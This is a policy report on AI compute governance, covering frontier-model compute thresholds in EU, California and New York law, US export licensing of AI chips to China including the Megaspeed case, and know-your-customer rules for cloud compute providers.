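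In California and New York, the threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. The model has used 11% of that, so neither company owes any duty for it, whatever its revenue. The revoked federal order would not have required a report on an ordinary language model of this size, though it had a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The federal draft that Sacks criticised would treat the model as a frontier model if Congress passed it with the threshold at 10^25.

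### How many models each number catches

When lawmakers chose these thresholds, 10^25 FLOP was below the compute used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2.1 × 10^25, and 10^26 was more than any known model had used. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the US figure arbitrary. No one has shown that models become dangerous at either threshold.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI estimates that only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, used more than 10^26. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they are above it.

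These figures are uncertain because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It worked backward from benchmark scores for many of the others. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exceeds California's threshold. A regulator can use such estimates to decide which companies to question, but could hardly fine a company based on them.

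Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted rapid growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as plausible extremes, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave these figures for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
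| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

Epoch AI counts a base model and everything built on it as one model, so a regulator that counted each variant would have many more models to deal with. But both forecasts assume that training runs keep growing. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If other developers follow Anthropic, the count will rise more slowly and exclude some of the most capable models.

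### What developers have to do

In the EU, a model that passes 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". The legal test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can argue that they don't, but it has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and carry out its duties while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

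These arguments will probably become more common. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, and GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is more than 90 times the threshold. The developer of a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP now has a fairly good case for being released from the extra duties, but the Commission must examine each case individually.

California's law, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two levels of duties. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks,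 and follow what they publish. They also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

New York shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, and state officials accept it without assessing the model, so the requirement is not equivalent to a licence.

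None of these laws requires developers to get permission to train a model, but Belfield describes how they could develop in that direction. Developers who now give advance notice of a training run could later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval, as with rocket launches. Regulators could also decide after testing whether a company may release its model. Approval before training would depend heavily on compute estimates, because the regulator would have no finished model to test.

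Developers calculate their own compute totals and report themselves. The EU finds out earliest because notification can come before training begins, while California's report comes when the model is released. The Commission can demand documents afterwards and check the number of chips against the hours of use. But a company that fails to notify may be hard to spot because outside estimates are rough. The cloud providers and data centres where training takes place could give regulators a second source of information, and the revoked US order did require reports on large computing clusters.

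### Who may change the number

The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend updates. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's regulator can write rules to carry out the law and ask for more information. The law does not expressly allow the regulator to change the threshold, but the regulator can recommend amendments in an annual report from 2028.

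An agency can change the threshold faster than a legislature can, which matters when the training compute of leading models grows several-fold a year. But companies have reason to worry about an agency that can extend its own authority by lowering the threshold. A sensible compromise would let the agency raise the threshold on its own but require a legislative vote to lower it, although raising it could also exempt a developer whose models had become more dangerous for the same compute.

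California's instructions for the annual review are useful to anyone drafting a threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### Compute as a first filter

Compute does well on the first two of those criteria, and its defenders rely on this. Like Belfield, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should be used to select models for closer examination, and tests to decide what follows. They do not think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs. They add that an outsider with access to hardware records can check the total compute used, and that a developer that cuts its compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model.

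Heim and Koessler also ask where the threshold should lie relative to the frontier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on their work to describe the trade-off. A threshold above the frontier applies to future models whose abilities are hard to predict. One at the frontier covers models that may already be dangerous, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The largest models are now close to 10^27, so the EU's threshold, though unchanged, has gone from the frontier to well below it.

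The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted. According to the summary of her argument in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore the compute that users apply to a model after its training.

Epoch AI's test of its own estimates gives a rough check on Hooker's first point. Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, and errors of up to fivefold were within the normal range, even though the method had been fitted to models of similar efficiency. If training compute determined capability exactly, the estimates would have been almost perfect. Two models with the same abilities can therefore differ severalfold in compute. This makes compute almost useless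 for judging which of the two models in the example above, at 8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is more dangerous. It is still quite useful for comparing a model at 10^23 FLOP with one at 10^26, and a first filter mainly has to sort models that far apart.

Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a smaller model into a larger one or use more compute at inference. The EU's counting rules address much of the first three, because they include the compute used to train reused weights. Neither the EU nor the state thresholds address the fourth. Ansari suggests that a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough extra compute when answering. These figures are illustrative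 rather than measured, but they show how much training compute could understate a model's capabilities.

Missed models are a bigger problem for a filter than false alarms, because a developer can contest a false alarm. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest against the 10^26 threshold. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 may have been below it, and California has no way to designate a model that its threshold misses. Its legislators foresaw something like this and wrote in the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day need further legislation. The EU sets a lower threshold, lets developers contest it, and can designate other models. This is closer to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, although it gives officials more work.

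### Other triggers

Capability tests track danger much more closely than compute does. But using them as the only trigger for developers' duties would be circular, because somebody would have to test every model to find out which ones the law required developers to test. The tests also come only after training, so they work better as a second stage after a compute filter, or as evidence for designating a model that the filter missed.

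"Effective compute" adjusts total training compute for improvements in method. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that uses it counts as 10^26 FLOP. Using this measure would address part of Hooker's criticism, but a regulator would need to know how much each developer's secret methods had improved, and developers may not know this precisely.

Legislators have also based thresholds on the cost of training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, according to another California State Assembly analysis. New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. A cost test spares developers with little money, but as computing gets cheaper,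 $100 million pays for a larger training run, and a model that would once have met the test no longer does.

New York replaced that spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and both laws count the revenue of affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its AI research into a subsidiary. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its model. A new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would have only the basic duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which can be out of date for a fast-growing company.

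A more thorough change would regulate the company instead of the model. Any company whose AI research exceeded a set amount of spending or compute would have to protect its models from theft, assess its internal systems and report incidents. The regulator would not need to decide which training run an experiment belonged to, or whether a distilled model was new. The duties would also cover models that a company uses for research but never releases. This approach suits leading developers, which may produce several important models from the same body of research.

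Research spending is also hard to define. Google would have to separate its spending on frontier models from its spending on search, advertising and maps, and would have an interest in undercounting the frontier work. A company-wide rule could also impose duties on a firm's harmless products because it makes a dangerous one, and would miss a small company that downloaded a powerful open model and trained it further for a few million dollars. A law could address both problems by placing security and reporting duties on large developers as companies, while using a compute threshold to decide which individual models need testing, with a power to designate models that fall below it.

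## Licensing the sale of AI chips

Governments use export licences to control which foreign buyers can get AI chips. Compute thresholds apply later, once a developer has the chips. The United States runs the most important licensing system because US companies design most of the world's AI chips. Since 2022 it has used that system mainly to limit what China can buy.

### How a licence works

Suppose an American company wants to sell 10,000 of Nvidia's H200s to an internet company in Beijing. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP, about 15,800. The seller has to work through the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces.

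Licensing starts with classifying the chip. A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the TPP limit by combining many small chips. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19, so it easily exceeds both limits.

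Next, the seller checks the destination. Shipments to China, including Hong Kong, need a licence. The location of the customer's headquarters also counts, so a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The seller also has to know who the customer is. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. BIS can act more quietly by sending a seller an "is informed" letter, which is formal notice that the company needs a licence to ship to a specific customer, as Gioino explains in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

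Finally, the seller considers what the customer will do with the chips. Some uses, such as weapons development, require a licence even when neither the chip nor the country would otherwise require one. The seller is responsible for what it knows, which under the regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

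If any of these checks shows that a licence is needed, the seller applies to BIS, which consults the other three departments. They normally have 30 days to respond, and disagreements go up through a series of committees. The decision depends heavily on the review policy for that type of export. A "presumption of denial" means the licence is refused unless the applicant can justify an exception, while "case-by-case review" means there is no default answer.

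BIS can attach conditions to its approval. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions for exporting H200s to China, which include testing by a third party in the United States, checks on the buyer's customers and safeguards against unauthorised remote access. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips.

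After delivery, BIS agents can visit the buyer to see whether the chips are where they should be. These end-use checks need the host government's cooperation and show only where the chips are on that day. Violators risk fines, prison and the loss of the right to export. According to the think tank CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), penalties have risen while the government has cut back on training and outreach, so companies increasingly have to work out the rules for themselves.

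### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a shipment from its factory can reach Beijing without entering the United States. US law covers such shipments through the foreign direct product rules, which apply to a foreign-made item if it meets two tests, one for the product and one for the destination. An item meets the product test if it is produced directly from certain US technology or software, or by a factory whose major equipment was produced that way. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets this test because TSMC depends on American equipment.

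For these chips, the destination test covers the whole world, so a chip from Taiwan needs the same licence as one from Texas. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS can also stop Chinese designers from having their own chips made abroad. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese companies to the Entity List with a special footnote. Any factory making their chips then needed a US licence to deliver them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Foreign manufacturers comply largely because they cannot easily do without American tools and customers.

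### Four years of changing rules

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by offering Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and introduced a measure of performance density, which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2 where a lighter set of controls began. Designers can aim for a published limit, and they first give up whatever it measures. Nvidia gave up most of the H100's arithmetic speed but kept very fast memory, so the H20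 was much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to most of the world. The framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers and also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, which left companies unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

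Policy on China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which effectively stopped sales. That summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. After a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would ["strengthen the American technology ecosystem"](#), which is more an industrial reason than a security one.

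### What China can buy now

The case-by-case policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, does not because its TPP is about 40,000.

Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the policy applies only to exports from the United States. A direct shipment from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. The H200s therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States, where a laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff, before going on to China. The detour has a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

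Washington approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips. This roughly fits EconoTimes's *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), which found more than 879,000 approved AI chips in US records. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

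Chips that the United States licenses for export to China must also clear China's import controls. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China. The Chinese government let in the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25 but was no longer shipping any, and it did not explain why.

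A Chinese company can thus still apply for H200s, but Nvidia is not currently supplying new ones. Reuters has reported that about 600,000 are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, 600,000 chips would cost about $15 billion, while $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or Nvidia recorded many of the sales elsewhere. Another 600,000 chips would add about 30% to China's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI's figures imply was equivalent to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

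### How many chips get through illegally

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled AI chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Smuggled chips can't be counted directly, so they worked from reported cases and market evidence. The range is wide largely because they had to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The median would amount to about 7% of the compute China had a year later, but the top of the range would be a much larger share.

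Prosecutions provide a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that 17 defendants in six investigations since Trump took office were accused of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". A billion dollars buys about 40,000 H100s, or fewer if the price includes the servers, so the alleged schemes probably involved tens of thousands of chips. Some of these chips may never have arrived. A rise in prosecutions can reflect either more smuggling or better policing.

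Smugglers often use simple methods. In a Texas case that prosecutors announced in December 2025, a network used false buyers to obtain Nvidia chips, and workers in US warehouses replaced the labels with those of an invented brand. A licence officer who sees only the paperwork is unlikely to notice this, which is one reason for the interest in chips that can report their location.

### The Megaspeed case

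Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Selling chips to a Singaporean company did not normally require a licence, but sales to Megaspeed would have required one if its ultimate parent was Chinese or if Nvidia knew that the chips would go on to China. Investigators have therefore looked into who owns the company and where its chips are.

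The government's account begins in 2024, when Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited Kessler's permission to do so. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the inquiry then stalled. These disputed accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, and Commerce says that it acted "strictly by the book".

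BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

The listing imposes a presumption of denial on everything that US export rules cover. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not assert that diversion had occurred. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covered foreign-made chips, because BIS had left out the footnote that usually extends a listing to them. BIS replied that its rules already covered all advanced AI chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Those rules apply worldwide, which supports BIS's answer, but the footnote might still have mattered for less powerful chips.

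On December 1 House committees questioned Jensen Huang for 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Huang maintained that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. The committee's Republicans said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks Nvidia had made. Their chairman called this "willful blindness", a serious accusation because the rules treat deliberately avoiding facts as knowing them.

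Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it. Bloomberg reported that Blackwell chips were found in a Chinese data centre linked to the company, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) notes that public records do not establish illegal diversion. The US and Singaporean investigations continue. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has told Commerce to preserve its records and list all the "is informed" letters it has sent since January 2025. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed.

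The Megaspeed case exposed a weakness in procedure, whatever investigators find about the chips. Officials were worried enough to send agents to Singapore, yet they left the company off the blacklist for well over a year, and further sales stopped only because Nvidia chose to stop them. One proposed law would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed, with restrictions in the meantime. Any licensing scheme would benefit from a general deadline of this kind. BIS has since addressed another part of the problem by requiring licences for chips going to Singapore and four other countries.

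Nvidia also created a board committee on export controls and national security in November. On November 30, the day before Huang's testimony, it announced a wider compliance programme, as Dille reports in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026). A chip designer can see patterns in orders that BIS cannot, so a serious programme could help a great deal. But Nvidia earns money from the sales that its compliance staff would have to stop. Outsiders can judge the programme better once they know how many orders Nvidia has refused under it and whether the company tracks chips beyond the first buyer.

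### Do the controls work?

Supporters say that the controls preserve an American lead and gain time. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. At the end of 2025, all of China had only slightly more than OpenAI alone. In a November 2026 letter, US senators cited estimates that Chinese frontier AI is six to nine months behind.

Some Chinese developers have said they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used most of his team's computing power and left little for research. Developers who want more chips have an incentive to complain, but Chinese buyers' willingness to deal with smugglers suggests that the shortage is real.

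None of this proves the controls caused the lead. US companies started earlier and spent more, so they would probably be ahead anyway. A gap of six to nine months could mean the controls have achieved little, or that China would have caught up without them.

Opponents argue that the controls cost American companies sales and encourage China to build its own industry. Jensen Huang has said that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". Nvidia no longer forecasts any data-centre revenue from China, where Chinese chips are replacing its own. Opponents also fear that other countries will turn to Chinese suppliers if American chips come with too many conditions. The protests against the AI Diffusion Rule show that allies dislike such conditions, but not that they would buy Huawei chips instead.

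Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of H200s complicates both arguments. Opponents can say that China learned from repeated changes in US policy not to rely on American chips. Supporters can answer that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022 and would have limited imports in any case. On either view, offering more Nvidia chips now is unlikely to make China abandon its own.

Better evidence could settle parts of the dispute:

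- **Unsold Chinese chips.** If Huawei sells every chip it can make, an imported H200 adds to China's total compute and takes no customer from Huawei. If Huawei has chips left over, imports may slow its growth, as opponents of the controls claim.
- **Nvidia's order book.** While other customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell them what China does not buy, and the controls cost it little revenue. The cost rises once supply catches up.
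- **Purchases in other countries.** A rising share of Chinese chips in new data centres in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, especially after the US tightens its rules, would support the claim that controls drive buyers away.
- **Chinese developers' actual compute.** If their models fall further behind when they have fewer chips, after counting rented and smuggled ones, the controls are buying time. If the gap stays the same, better algorithms are making up for the missing hardware.

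### From national security to safety

These controls are meant to keep computing power from a rival state, not to make AI models safe. BIS does not ask whether a buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities, and a laboratory in Beijing faces a presumption of denial for a B200 regardless of how careful it is. Even a reckless developer in Texas can buy any number of B200s without a licence, because a sale inside the United States is not an export.

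A safety regulator could nevertheless reuse much of the export licensing system, including the performance measures used to decide which chips need a licence, the tracing of a customer's ultimate parent company and the inspections after delivery. The conditional licence may be the most useful part. BIS already makes H200 sales depend on whether the buyer screens its own customers. A safety regulator could set similar conditions to carry out Belfield's proposal to keep chips from companies that refuse oversight. To cover American buyers, Congress would first have to extend licensing to domestic sales.

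Other features of the export system would suit domestic safety licensing poorly. Congress has exempted export-licensing decisions from most of the usual procedures, so courts have little power to review them. That may be tolerable when the applicant wants to supply a strategic rival, but a domestic safety licence would need the right of appeal that Sastry and colleagues recommend. Export policy is also open to bargaining: the government has traded access to the H20 for a share of revenue and eased its rules on the H200 after a summit. If developers expected a safety regulator to make similar deals, they would have good reason to spend money on lobbying before safety.

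## Checking who rents computing power

Export licences cover the movement of chips, but a developer can use chips remotely. A company in Shenzhen that wanted 2,000 H100s for three months would need a licence to import them. Until November 2026, it could instead rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its code and training text over the internet and download the finished model. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so BIS had no shipment to China to license.

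In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting a foreigner run software on an American server was not an export, as long as the user could not download the program.

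A government can close this gap by requiring cloud providers to check their customers, as the Biden administration proposed, or by holding a chip's supplier and owner responsible for who ends up using it. The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 takes the second approach, although companies can only comply with it by checking their customers too.

### Know your customer

Banks must identify customers before opening accounts for them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out compute. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and adjust it as the technology changed. It would tell providers which records to keep and which customers to report. It would also need staff who could work with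 the industry to design and enforce the scheme, and agreements with other countries so that customers could not avoid the rules by renting compute abroad.

Suppose the Shenzhen company's request reaches a provider through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. A scheme of this type would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider establishes the customer's identity from its registration papers, address and means of payment, and looks it up on the government's blacklists. At this stage it sees a Malaysian company with a clean record.
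2. It then asks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. US bank rules define these as anyone with at least 25% of the shares, plus one person who runs the company. This step leads to Shenzhen.
3. It works out the size of the job. At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If that is below the threshold, the provider keeps its records and does nothing more.
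4. If the job is above the threshold and the customer meets the government's description of a high-risk entity, the provider reports it.
5. The government can then let the job go ahead, attach conditions or tell the provider to refuse.

A provider can also end access later if it learns something new about the customer, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip it has sold. Egan and Heim consider this kind of control more precise and flexible than the alternatives.

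The second step causes the most trouble in banking because owners change, and a form that was accurate in January may be wrong by June. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes how the US Treasury's financial crimes office was still proposing changes to how often banks must collect the information in November 2026, more than eight years after the duty took effect. The task would be easier for cloud providers in one respect, because few companies rent thousands of AI chips, while a bank has millions of business customers.

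### The cloud proposal of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a customer-identification rule for American cloud providers. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Each provider would have certified its procedures to the Commerce Department once a year. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to report it. The department could also have told providers to refuse customers from a particular country, or to restrict what those customers could do.

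Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal would have required identity checks however little computing power a customer rented. The checks would have applied even to a foreigner renting a web server for a few dollars a month. They would also have affected Americans, since a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. Most of the cost would therefore have come from checking customers who had nothing to do with AI.

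The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on training. The revocation did not affect the order he had signed in January 2021, which was the basis for the identity checks.

BIS has since made customer checks a condition of its H200 licences, but the condition does not bind a cloud provider that obtained its chips without a licence.

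### What a provider can see

A provider records details for billing and, without reading the customer's data, can also measure how much power the chips draw, the traffic between servers and to and from the internet, and how much the customer writes to storage. How much more it sees depends on the contract. If the customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system, the provider cannot easily look at what the processors are doing. Recent Nvidia chips can also encrypt their work so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

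The outside measurements are enough to make a reasonable guess about whether a customer is training a model or running one.

| Measurement | Typical large training run | Typical service for users | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | Thousands at once, for weeks | Varies with demand | Long rentals are cheaper, so companies use them for both |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy bursts at every step, across the whole cluster | Mostly within small groups of servers | A very large model needs many servers even to answer questions |
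| Traffic to the internet | Little | Constant short requests and answers | Nobody is waiting for the answers when a model processes documents in bulk |
| Power | High, with rises and dips on all chips together | Higher by day than by night | A customer can add useless work to smooth the pattern |
| Storage | Regular saves of the whole model | Mainly reading | A customer can save less often, or elsewhere |

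*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang et al., 2022) provides labelled records of processor and memory use from a university's cluster so that others can develop ways of recognising jobs. These records are a good start, but the university's users had no reason to disguise their jobs, so a method that is accurate on them may be less accurate when a customer is trying to mislead the provider.

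Changes in how developers train models have also blurred the distinction between training and inference. Much of a reinforcement learning run consists of inference, because the model produces answers that a grading program then scores. A developer may rent one cluster solely for producing these answers and update the model elsewhere. To the provider, that cluster would look like an ordinary inference service with unusually few users.

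Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms, because very large training runs are rare. If a provider had 1,000 big jobs, 10 of them training runs that a law covers, a classifier that correctly labeled 95% of each kind would find 9 or 10 of the runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Roughly five out of six alarms would be false. A provider could reasonably use such results to decide which customers to question, but it would need better evidence before cutting one off.

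### The rule of November 2026

A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely avoids the problem of telling training from inference. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to certain customers. The requirement applies whether those customers train models or run them.

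A volume is significant if the TPP of all the relevant chips adds up to more than 12 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the chips can be in a single data centre or in "linked" ones, which are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. An operator serving Chinese customers with 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Singapore would be over the threshold if it ran the two sites as one system, but not if they were separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest.

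These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, but only China rents AI chips in large numbers. The Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore counts as Chinese. A Malaysian company with a Chinese shareholder might not, if its ultimate parent is Malaysian. Data centres and chip exporters must still investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those places, so the duty to investigate is broader than the duty to get a licence.

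BIS decides applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, because it does not consider them the same security threat. To apply this exemption, a provider has to know what the chips are being used for. That will make it hard to enforce, since a company such as ByteDance both runs recommenders and develops language models, and newer recommenders use much the same kind of network as language models. The provider may have little evidence beyond the customer's assurance and a clause in the contract.

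#### Chips already in place

If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence for the change of use, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the export rules' usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

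Data centres that served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". This gives data centres good reason to take the rule seriously if they plan to buy next year's chips, but much less if they already have all the chips they want.

#### Five more countries

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Chips for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So an American cloud company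 can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one to rent 2,000 of the H100s there to the Shenzhen company.

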